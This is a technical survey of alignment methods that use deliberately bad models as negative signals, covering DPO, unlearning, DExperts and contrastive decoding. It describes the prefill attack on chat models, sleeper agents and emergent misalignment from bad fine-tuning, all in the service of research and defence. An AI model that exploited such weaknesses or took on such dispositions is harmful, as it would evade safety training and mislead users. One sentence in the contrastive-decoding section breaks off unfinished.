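# Deliberately bad models as a negative signal in AI alignment

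## What it means to learn from a deliberately bad model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most methods for making such a model behave well give it good behaviour to copy. A smaller family of methods uses the output of a deliberately bad model as a negative signal. A deliberately bad model is one that somebody has trained, prompted or chosen because it shows a behaviour that another model should avoid, such as writing insults, inventing facts or giving harmful advice. A negative signal is any use of its output that makes similar output less likely. Nearly all of these methods work by arithmetic on the probabilities that models assign to text. They belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

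### From scores to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an illustrative model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

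The probabilities themselves come from a set of raw scores. The model computes one score, or logit, for each token, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the logit of "all" in the example above is lowered by 1 and the other three are unchanged, the probability of "all" drops from 0.44 to about 0.22. The other probabilities increase in proportion to their previous values, with "the" rising to 0.46, "your" to 0.21 and "that" to 0.11. Lowering one token's probability always raises the probability of others, whether or not they are any better.

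The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products are tiny, so the formulas below use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Training on good answers

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next token across a huge amount of text, written by people with varied aims and abilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting problem. A developer may well want a model to contain the information that half of all people believe some misconception, but not to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

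The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: further training on prompts with good answers attached. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for SFT is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the good answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that whole answer after that prompt. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training set. The loss is low when the model gives the good answers high probability. At each step the training program works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. This is gradient descent.

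The bluntest way to teach a model from bad examples is gradient ascent, which keeps the same formula but reverses the step, so that training raises the loss on unwanted text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reason that if descent on certain examples taught a model something, ascent on the same examples should roughly undo it. This kind of removal is called machine unlearning, and the examples whose influence it tries to remove are called the forget set. But the loss can rise without limit, and in their experiments gradient ascent alone soon made the model produce gibberish.

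### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the original recipe people compare two answers that the fine-tuned model has produced and mark the one they prefer. Rafailov and colleagues devised direct preference optimization (DPO) to train on such pairs without any intermediate machinery. Its loss is

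$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The chosen answer is $y_c$ and the rejected answer is $y_r$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The shift $s(y)$ is therefore the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began, and the average now runs over all the preference pairs. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

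The remaining symbol, $\beta$, is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older and more laborious method that DPO replaces. In that method, a separate reward model scores the answers, and training maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the distance from the reference. In the DPO loss, when $\beta$ is high, a small shift in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss near zero.

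Before the first training step, the model and the reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = \log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen answer's by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, because it depends only on the difference between the two shifts.

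Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one. The lowering is the negative signal. Both changes have the same weight, which is largest when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one and shrinks as the model favors the chosen answer more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

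### Where a bad model comes from

The most direct way to get a bad model is to fine-tune one on bad text. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic. They call the resulting model an anti-expert and subtract its predictions during generation. Training on about 650 comments, which took some three minutes on one graphics processor, was enough to make it useful.

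Fine-tuning a model on bad text about one subject can make it misbehave on others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) starts from Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose answers an automatic judge rated as aligned more than 95% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they scored below 3 on the judge's scale from 0 to 9. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data, but they also appeared on questions about worldview and everyday relationships. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. A bad model built to be subtracted may therefore have faults that its maker did not intend.

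*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses fine-tuning on small datasets to create "model organisms", which are models with a known, controlled fault. One is trained only on conversations in which a user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, then tested to see whether it also confirms wrong answers. Model organisms are mostly made to be studied, but bad models used as a negative signal are made the same way.

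Prompting a model to behave badly requires no training. Chat models usually run with a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's input to set the model's role and tone. A developer can get bad answers out of an otherwise good model by describing a rude or dishonest assistant there. Prompting doesn't change the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so deleting the description brings back the good model.

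A smaller model is often bad enough to supply the rejected answers without being trained to misbehave. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took their chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, an ordinary but weaker model with about a fiftieth as many weights.

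Finally, the negative examples can come from the model's own mistakes. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling 16 answers from the model, then using the most frequent wrong answer as the rejected one and the correct answer as the chosen one. This trains the model against the error it is most likely to make.

### Why use bad examples at all

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negating Negatives* that one reason to learn from bad answers is that people recognise and collect them more readily than good ones, since what counts as an ideal answer is often ambiguous. They also found that the chosen answers in existing preference datasets were only marginally less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. A model that imitates those answers learns harmful behaviour as well as helpful behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that judging which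 of two answers is better is often easier than getting an expert to write a good one, but that supports using comparisons rather than bad examples in particular.

The other part lies in the SFT loss, which contains only the probability of the correct token. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, point out that it therefore puts no direct penalty on any particular wrong token. Softmax lowers the probability of other tokens when the correct one rises, but it does not target the harmful ones. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen answers from a public preference dataset, and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose too, sometimes above that of the chosen ones. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, a vocabulary and a conversational form, so training on one also makes much of the other more likely. OPT-350M is tiny by current standards,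 and the size of the effect may differ in larger models, but the loss lacks a direct penalty on wrong tokens at any scale.

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, found the same limit in a different way. In a small experiment, Kolář tried to keep Qwen3-4B aligned while fine-tuning it on data that tends to corrupt it. DPO with the model's own misbehaviour as the rejected answers worked, but attempts with SFT alone, which uses no negative examples, did not.

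Bad examples don't show a model what to do instead. A model can avoid being toxic by producing gibberish, for example, and Duan and colleagues warn that merely minimising the probability of bad answers makes a model useless. Practical methods therefore nearly always add another constraint, such as a chosen answer to move towards or a reference model to stay near.

### Where the negative signal enters

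Developers can apply a negative signal while a model generates text, in its weights, in its training loss, or in its preference data. To apply it in the weights, they use a task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from. If the fine-tuning made the model toxic, subtracting the task vector from the original weights should make the original model less toxic.

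| Where the signal enters | What the developer does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Subtracts a bad model's logits at every token | DExperts, in which Liu and colleagues subtract a toxic model |
| Weights | Subtracts the change that bad fine-tuning made to the weights | Task vectors from a toxic model |
| Loss | Trains with a loss that grows with the probability of bad text | Negative preference optimization, by Zhang and colleagues |
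| Preference data | Uses a bad model's answers as the rejected half of each pair | Olmo 3, with rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B |

Subtraction during generation leaves the good model's weights unchanged, so a developer can adjust the subtraction or turn it off. However, the bad model has to run alongside the good one for every token, and anyone who has the good model's weights can run it without the subtraction. A developer needs to edit the weights only once, and the edit adds no computation during generation. The two training methods need only bad text, which can come from the bad model or from human writers.

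Those two routes overlap, because preference pairs also act on the model through a loss. In the loss row, the developer changes the loss formula, while in the preference-data row, the developer keeps a standard formula, usually DPO, and changes where the rejected answers come from.

### Three questions for every case

An evaluation of any of these methods should check whether the method reduced the bad behaviour, what else it reduced, and whether it removed the behaviour or only suppressed it.

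Whether the behaviour appears to have fallen depends a good deal on how it is measured. Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic, which catches rare toxic outputs that an average would hide. An automatic classifier judged each continuation, but because such classifiers make systematic errors, they also had human raters compare outputs. Kolář used another language model as judge and found that it marked answers down to 85 or 90 out of 100 when a human reader would have seen nothing misaligned in them.

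In unlearning research, Zhang and colleagues distinguish forget quality, which is how thoroughly the unwanted material has been removed, from model utility, which is how well the model still does everything else. Side effects reduce model utility. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question has good forget quality, in a sense, but is useless. Milder damage is more common and easier to miss. It includes clumsier or more repetitive text, lost knowledge, and overcorrection, in which the model loses harmless behaviour because it resembles the harmful kind.

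Telling removal from suppression is the hardest of the three, since an absent behaviour and a dormant one look alike until the dormant one is triggered. Zhang and colleagues set a strict standard for unlearning, a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, but retraining a large model is usually too expensive. Negative examples drawn from a model's own failures can cover only failures that have already appeared. Kolář tried the self-correction method on a sleeper agent, a model with a bad behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The method detected and corrected nothing while the behaviour was dormant, but it did correct the behaviour once the trigger had brought it out.

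*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In the one model it studies, keeping a small set of directions out of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning on bad data prevented broad misalignment. After fine-tuning without this safeguard, none of the weight edits it tried removed the misaligned disposition.

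## DExperts: subtracting a toxic model's predictions during text generation

Liu and colleagues devised DExperts mainly to stop models from producing toxic text. It runs three models side by side: the base model whose output needs detoxifying, an anti-expert trained further on toxic comments, and an expert trained further on comments that no annotator found toxic. At every token, DExperts adds the expert's logits to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's.

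### The rule

Given the same text so far, the base model, the expert and the anti-expert produce the logits $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$. DExperts draws the next token from

$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$ the base model runs as usual.

The rule is easier to read as a product of probabilities. For a token $v$, the softmax formula gives $z(v) = \log P(v) + \log Z$, where $Z$, the sum in its denominator, is the same for every token. Rewriting all three sets of logits this way gives

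$$z(v) + \alpha\,\big(z^+(v) - z^-(v)\big) = \log P(v) + \alpha \log \frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)} + \text{constant}$$

Adding a constant to every logit has no effect on softmax, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. What remains is

$$\tilde P(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

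DExperts adjusts a word's probability using the ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities, not the anti-expert's probability alone. A word such as "the" gets a high probability from both models, so the ratio is close to 1 and the word's probability barely changes. An ordinary word that no list of banned words would catch can still lose probability in a context where it would lead to toxic text. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his".

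Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the anti-expert strongly favours B:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

At $\alpha = 1$, multiplying the base probabilities by the ratios gives 1.25, 0.05 and 0.4. Dividing each by their total, 1.7, gives the new probabilities. At $\alpha = 2$ the ratios are squared first, so the products are 3.125, 0.008 and 0.8. After dividing by the total, token B's probability is about 0.002, down from 0.3 in the base model. Token C's probability rises at first and then falls, because its ratio is slightly lower than A's. As $\alpha$ grows further, the token with the highest ratio takes nearly all the probability, whatever the base model predicted.

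### Why the unlikely tokens go first

The ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A nonsensical fourth token in the example might have a probability of 0.0001 from the base model, 0.001 from the expert and 0.00001 from the anti-expert, which gives a ratio of 100. At $\alpha = 2$ the rule multiplies the token's base probability by 10,000, so it comes up about one time in five instead of once in 10,000. Models' estimates for such rare tokens are unreliable, so a ratio of this size may well be noise.

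Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the base model's list before they bring in the other two models. This keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, A, B and C stay and the fourth token is removed. The expert and the anti-expert can then reorder the remaining tokens, but they can't bring back one that had almost no probability under the base model. Contrastive decoding prevents the same problem with its plausibility constraint.

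### The 2021 experiment

The base model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights and was already small when the work came out. The training comments came from a public collection released by Jigsaw, a Google unit. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none did. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. To test the method, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, with $\alpha = 2$. Perspective API, Jigsaw's automatic tool, scored each continuation for toxicity.

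The results below include two rival methods. DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic web text. GeDi uses a smaller language model to estimate, for each possible next token, how likely the text is to be toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the output, and a low value is a rough sign of fluent text. The last column measures variety by counting the different three-token sequences among a prompt's continuations, adjusted for length.

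| Model | Share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DExperts with small experts | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |

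DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by three quarters, with a modest loss of fluency. The small expert and anti-expert, with 124 million weights each, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones, though the text was less fluent. A bad model can therefore be much smaller than the model it corrects.

Human raters found a smaller difference. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and judged DExperts the less toxic model 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 so, with equal fluency. Much of the gap between the human and automatic results probably comes from how toxicity was measured. The automatic measure counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, whereas raters compared single continuations, which are mostly harmless from either model and so differ little in toxicity.

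DExperts can work with an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic data. Combined with an expert trained on an equally small sample, it reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. Training on larger samples reduced it further. This matters for suppressing kinds of speech for which no large labelled collection exists.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through OpenAI's online service. The service returned log-probabilities for just the top 100 tokens at each step, so they adjusted those and sampled from them. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The method can therefore be used without the base model's weights if its token probabilities are available.

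DExperts also needs all the models to divide text into the same tokens, because it subtracts one model's logit for each token from another's. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary, but many later models don't share one, and *AlignBeam* (2026) calls this requirement the central limitation of earlier methods that mix models' logits.

Running three models slows generation. On one graphics processor, a 20-token continuation took 0.094 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.186 seconds with the small expert and anti-expert, and 0.334 seconds with the large ones. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can be misused, since reversing the sign of $\alpha$ makes it generate toxic text.

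### What the non-toxic expert adds

The expert alone generated text that was nearly as toxic as GPT-2's and much less fluent. But removing it from the combination raised the toxic share from 0.128 to 0.191 and made the output less fluent and less varied, so its value must come from the comparison with the anti-expert.

A simplified model shows how. Fine-tuning on online comments teaches a model two things at once: how people write comments, and whatever distinguishes the particular comments in the training set. Let the factor $c(v)$ stand for the change that comment style makes to a token's probability, $t(v)$ for the change due to toxic content, and $n(v)$ for the change due to non-toxic content. Then, leaving out the rescaling, $P^- = P\,c\,t$ and $P^+ = P\,c\,n$, so that

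$$\frac{P^+}{P^-} = \frac{n}{t}$$

With the expert included, the comment style cancels out of the ratio. Without it, the ratio is $P/P^- = 1/(c\,t)$, so the rule penalises everything typical of online comments along with the toxicity. Liu and colleagues likewise say that an expert from the same domain provides a more effective contrast.

Dropping the expert has a second effect. The anti-expert-only variant uses the base model as its own expert, so $z^+ = z$ and the rule becomes

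$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^-\big)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the three tokens above get probabilities of about 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06. Token C falls from 0.2 to 0.06 even though the base model and the anti-expert give it the same probability, so nothing marks it as toxic. It falls because the method multiplies the base model's logits by 3, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. This probably explains part of the lost variety.

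A test on sentiment exposed a more basic weakness of subtraction alone. Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then tried to steer GPT-2 towards positive text. On neutral prompts, 50% of GPT-2's own continuations were positive. Subtracting the negative model alone raised that to 61%, and using both models raised it to 94%. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, subtraction alone produced positive text only 4% of the time, against 36% for the pair. They also ran the pair at a higher strength, 3.2 instead of 2, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, most text that isn't negative isn't positive either. Subtraction alone suits toxicity better because almost any non-toxic continuation will do.

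### Harm to minority dialects

The cancellation works only for features that the toxic and non-toxic comments share equally, and dialect is not one of them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why comments that are in African-American English or mention minority groups are labeled toxic too often. Annotators who don't know the dialect misread it as offensive, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities and so mentions them. A model trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

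They tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium: DAPT, GeDi, output filtering, and PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity during generation. They did not test DExperts. To measure the damage, they computed perplexity on existing non-toxic tweets. Higher perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting that kind of language. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, their term for English as white Americans typically write it, and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities.

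Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and with GeDi at high strength it was almost 400 times as high. When judging which continuations stayed on topic, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's to GPT-2's half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in white-aligned English. The affected tweets were not toxic, so this was overcorrection.

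DExperts very likely has the same problem, though these experiments didn't measure it. Its anti-expert was trained on the same Jigsaw comments that Xu and colleagues used, and they attribute the harm to the labels rather than to any one technique. If African-American English is more common in the toxic comments than in the non-toxic ones, the anti-expert gives it more probability than the expert does, and DExperts then makes it less likely in the generated text. The strict standard for non-toxic comments may make this worse, because one annotator's misreading was enough to exclude a comment from the expert's training data.

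*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxification hurt the modelling of African-American English more than that of white-aligned English. After detoxification, the automatic scorer still rated continuations of African-American English prompts as considerably more toxic than those of white-aligned English prompts, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both. A developer who relied on the scorer would think there was more toxicity to remove, raise $\alpha$, and suppress more of the dialect.

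Newer alignment data has not clearly solved this. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on preference pairs translated into African-American English using a rule-based method. Agreement with human preferences fell by 4 percentage points on average. All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions of answers higher than the translated ones, but only six favored the mainstream versions when people had written both texts. The bias against the dialect itself is therefore less certain than the loss of accuracy.

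### The 2026 replication and newer models

Toxicity scores from 2021 can't be compared directly with later ones, because Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective API, often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* and found about half as many toxic prompts, although the text had not changed. They also rescored the published outputs of six models and methods, including DExperts. The scores changed, but DExperts ranked about the same relative to most of the others.

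*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small and the original expert and anti-expert, generating one continuation per prompt. Without correction, 4.2% of the continuations were toxic, and with DExperts none were. The 4.2% is closer to the 52% reported in 2021 than it looks, because if every continuation had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, about two thirds of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. By the same arithmetic, the 2021 result for DExperts corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 180. The 2026 result therefore supports the original finding, but it doesn't show that DExperts removes toxicity completely.

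The text kept repeating itself, so they had to lower $\alpha$ from 2 to 1.5 and add a repetition penalty. They report no scores for fluency or variety, so we don't know how much of either was lost to get the perfect result.

Their second test used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean minority groups without using slurs. On these prompts, 98.5% of continuations were safe. Surana and colleagues interpret this result as a robustness gap, in which an anti-expert trained on open abuse misses coded abuse. That is plausible, but they don't report how often uncorrected GPT-2 gave unsafe continuations on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether the remaining 1.5% is a small part of the original rate or most of it.

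Surana and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown with DExperts, from 0.2 to 2 seconds per continuation. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so most of the extra time probably comes from the implementation. Generating each continuation took 3.2 seconds for the ToxiGen prompts, but the limit there was 30 tokens instead of 20, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. Surana and colleagues instead take the increase as a sign that harder prompts need more computation.

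For larger models, the best evidence concerns the variant without an expert. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) trained a separate toxic model for each base model. They used a different toxicity scorer and counted a prompt as toxic if any of its 25 continuations was toxic. On LLaMA2-7B, an open model about nine times the size of GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic prompts fell from 0.58 to 0.45 and perplexity rose from 8.56 to 9.91. On Falcon-7B, another open model, the share fell from 0.60 to 0.30, but perplexity rose from 10.69 to 28.71. They tuned the subtraction strength for each model. This mattered because a strength of 1.8 raised perplexity to 69 on GPT-2 XL but only to 26 on OPT-6.7B.

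Their own method avoids the vocabulary requirement. Instead of correcting each model's output, they apply the subtraction to GPT-2 XL once, have it write a small set of texts, and fine-tune other models on those texts. On LLaMA2-7B this reduced the share of toxic output to 0.29, lower than direct subtraction had, without training a new toxic model or tuning hyperparameters. But the output was much less varied, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 41.7% to 36.3%. Lu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this training has a similar effect to subtracting a toxic task vector from the weights.

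DExperts also works better in some languages than in others. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the multilingual model mGPT and compared it with Goodtriever, which uses the same formula but replaces the two fine-tuned models with lookups in stores of toxic and non-toxic text. Across six well-resourced languages, including English, DExperts lowered the average worst-case toxicity score by 28% and Goodtriever by 38%. The DExperts reduction ranged from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian. For Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where both methods relied on translated training text, the reductions were 12% for DExperts and 31% for Goodtriever. Goodtriever's results show that the negative signal can come directly from a collection of toxic text, without training a model on it.

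### An unaligned base model as the negative

Chat models come with a ready-made bad model. Each begins as a pretrained model without safety training, and that earlier version has the same size and vocabulary. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, subtracted it from the finished chat model. (In their work "base model" means this unaligned predecessor, whereas in DExperts it means the model under correction.)

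They targeted the prefill attack, in which an attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The attack works because safety training mostly changes how answers begin, so after the opening the chat model behaves much as it did before that training. Bach and colleagues compared the chat model's predictions with those of the model before safety training at each position in an answer, and found a large difference in the first tokens that soon shrank.

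At each step they find the tokens to which the predecessor gives a higher probability than the chat model does. From the logit of each such token they subtract

$$\alpha\,\big(z_{\text{predecessor}} - z_{\text{chat}}\big)$$

which leaves $(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{chat}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{predecessor}}$. This is the anti-expert-only rule of DExperts, applied to part of the vocabulary. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, the success rate of attacks with a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

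The tokens that lost probability most often were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, not harmful vocabulary. The subtraction seems to work by keeping the whole answer in the chat model's style, in which refusals are likely, rather than by blocking dangerous content. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and the score on ToxiGen, used here as a test of ability, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Scores on seven other benchmarks changed by less than one point. But in most of these tests the model only picks among given answers, so they would not reveal clumsy or broken prose.

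Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did judge written answers in *CARE*, and found that subtraction severely damaged their quality. They subtracted the predictions of an "uncensored" copy of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had also prompted to be unsafe. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

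The formula probably explains much of the collapse. Hu and colleagues used $z - \alpha z^-$, without the factor $1+\alpha$ on the good model's logits. At $\alpha = 1$, each token's score depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Where the models agree, as a chat model and its uncensored copy must on most harmless text, this ratio is 1 for sensible and absurd tokens alike, so the good model's predictions cancel out. The collapse is weak evidence against DExperts because the DExperts rule keeps the base model's prediction in full.

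Hu and colleagues got better results by applying the subtraction only where necessary. A separate classifier checks the answer while the last 40 tokens are still hidden from the user. If it flags them, the system deletes them and generates replacements using the subtraction. Harmful answers fell to 4.57%, lower than with constant subtraction, and overall quality was 49.63 instead of 0.01. However, they got a similar rate of harmful answers (4.53%) and higher quality (55.95) without the bad model, by having the main model write a short criticism of its flagged answer before continuing.

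Bach and colleagues avoided the extra computation during generation in another way, by training the correction into the weights. A student model learns to match a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the predecessor's, which is the anti-expert-only rule at $\alpha = 0.2$. A further penalty makes the 100 tokens that the predecessor favours most in harmful contexts less likely. They tested the trained models with longer forced openings, which are harder to defend against than the four-token one. The attack's success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. MMLU accuracy stayed within one point of its original value on all three.

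## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker or hallucinating model

DExperts needs a collection of toxic comments to train its anti-expert. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) avoided this extra training by using an ordinary small model from the large model's family as the bad model. They had noticed that the usual faults of large language models, such as repeating a phrase or drifting off the subject, are worse in small ones. Contrastive decoding therefore picks tokens to which the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small model does. Later researchers tried to reduce hallucination (plausible but false text) by replacing the small model with one made to state falsehoods.

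### The score

Li and colleagues call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. (Unlike the expert in DExperts, this one is the model under correction.) Each possible next token $v$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p_{\text{expert}}(v) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(v) = \log \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(v)}{p_{\text{amateur}}(v)}$$

In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The expert assigns substantial probability to repeating those names and only 0.1 to "1961", the correct continuation. The amateur assigns "1961" a much lower probability than the expert does, so "1961" scores higher than the repeated names.

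Measurements on Wikipedia text show the same reversal. The expert's average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for human-written text, so a program that searches for the most probable text will end up repeating itself. The average contrastive score was higher for the human-written text, at 0.62 compared with 0.21 for the repetitive text.

Unlike the DExperts rule, this score contains only the ratio. The answers of Hu and colleagues' model collapsed at a setting that also used only the ratio, so contrastive decoding needs a second rule to keep the text sensible.

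### The plausibility constraint

Suppose the expert gives a sensible token a probability of 0.9 and the amateur gives it 0.6. The ratio is 1.5. An absurd token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00000001

The plausibility constraint removes such tokens before the comparison. It keeps a token only if

$$p_{\text{expert}}(v) \ge \gamma \, \max_{w}\, p_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold between 0 and 1 and the maximum is the probability of the expert's favourite token. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1. In the example, a token then needs a probability of at least 0.09, and the absurd one is out.

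Their own experiments produced an even more extreme case. In the passage about Hawaii, the expert gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the amateur gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$, so the token scored 10.6, far above "1961".

The constraint also keeps contrastive decoding from rejecting tokens that are obviously right. The models split the word "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its score is therefore only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations, but none of those passes the threshold. Once the expert gives its top token a probability above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the amateur has no influence on the choice.

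The method fails without the constraint. Li and colleagues used MAUVE, which measures how similar generated text is to human text on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the constraint lowered MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01 and raised perplexity from about 18 to about 200,000.

### The 2022 results and the choice of amateur

The original model pairs were OPT-13B with OPT-125M and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small, all weak by current standards. Each pair continued news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories for 256 tokens. On average, human raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Part of the gain came from the search procedure, which follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the highest-scoring one, because sampling from the same scores gave somewhat worse text.

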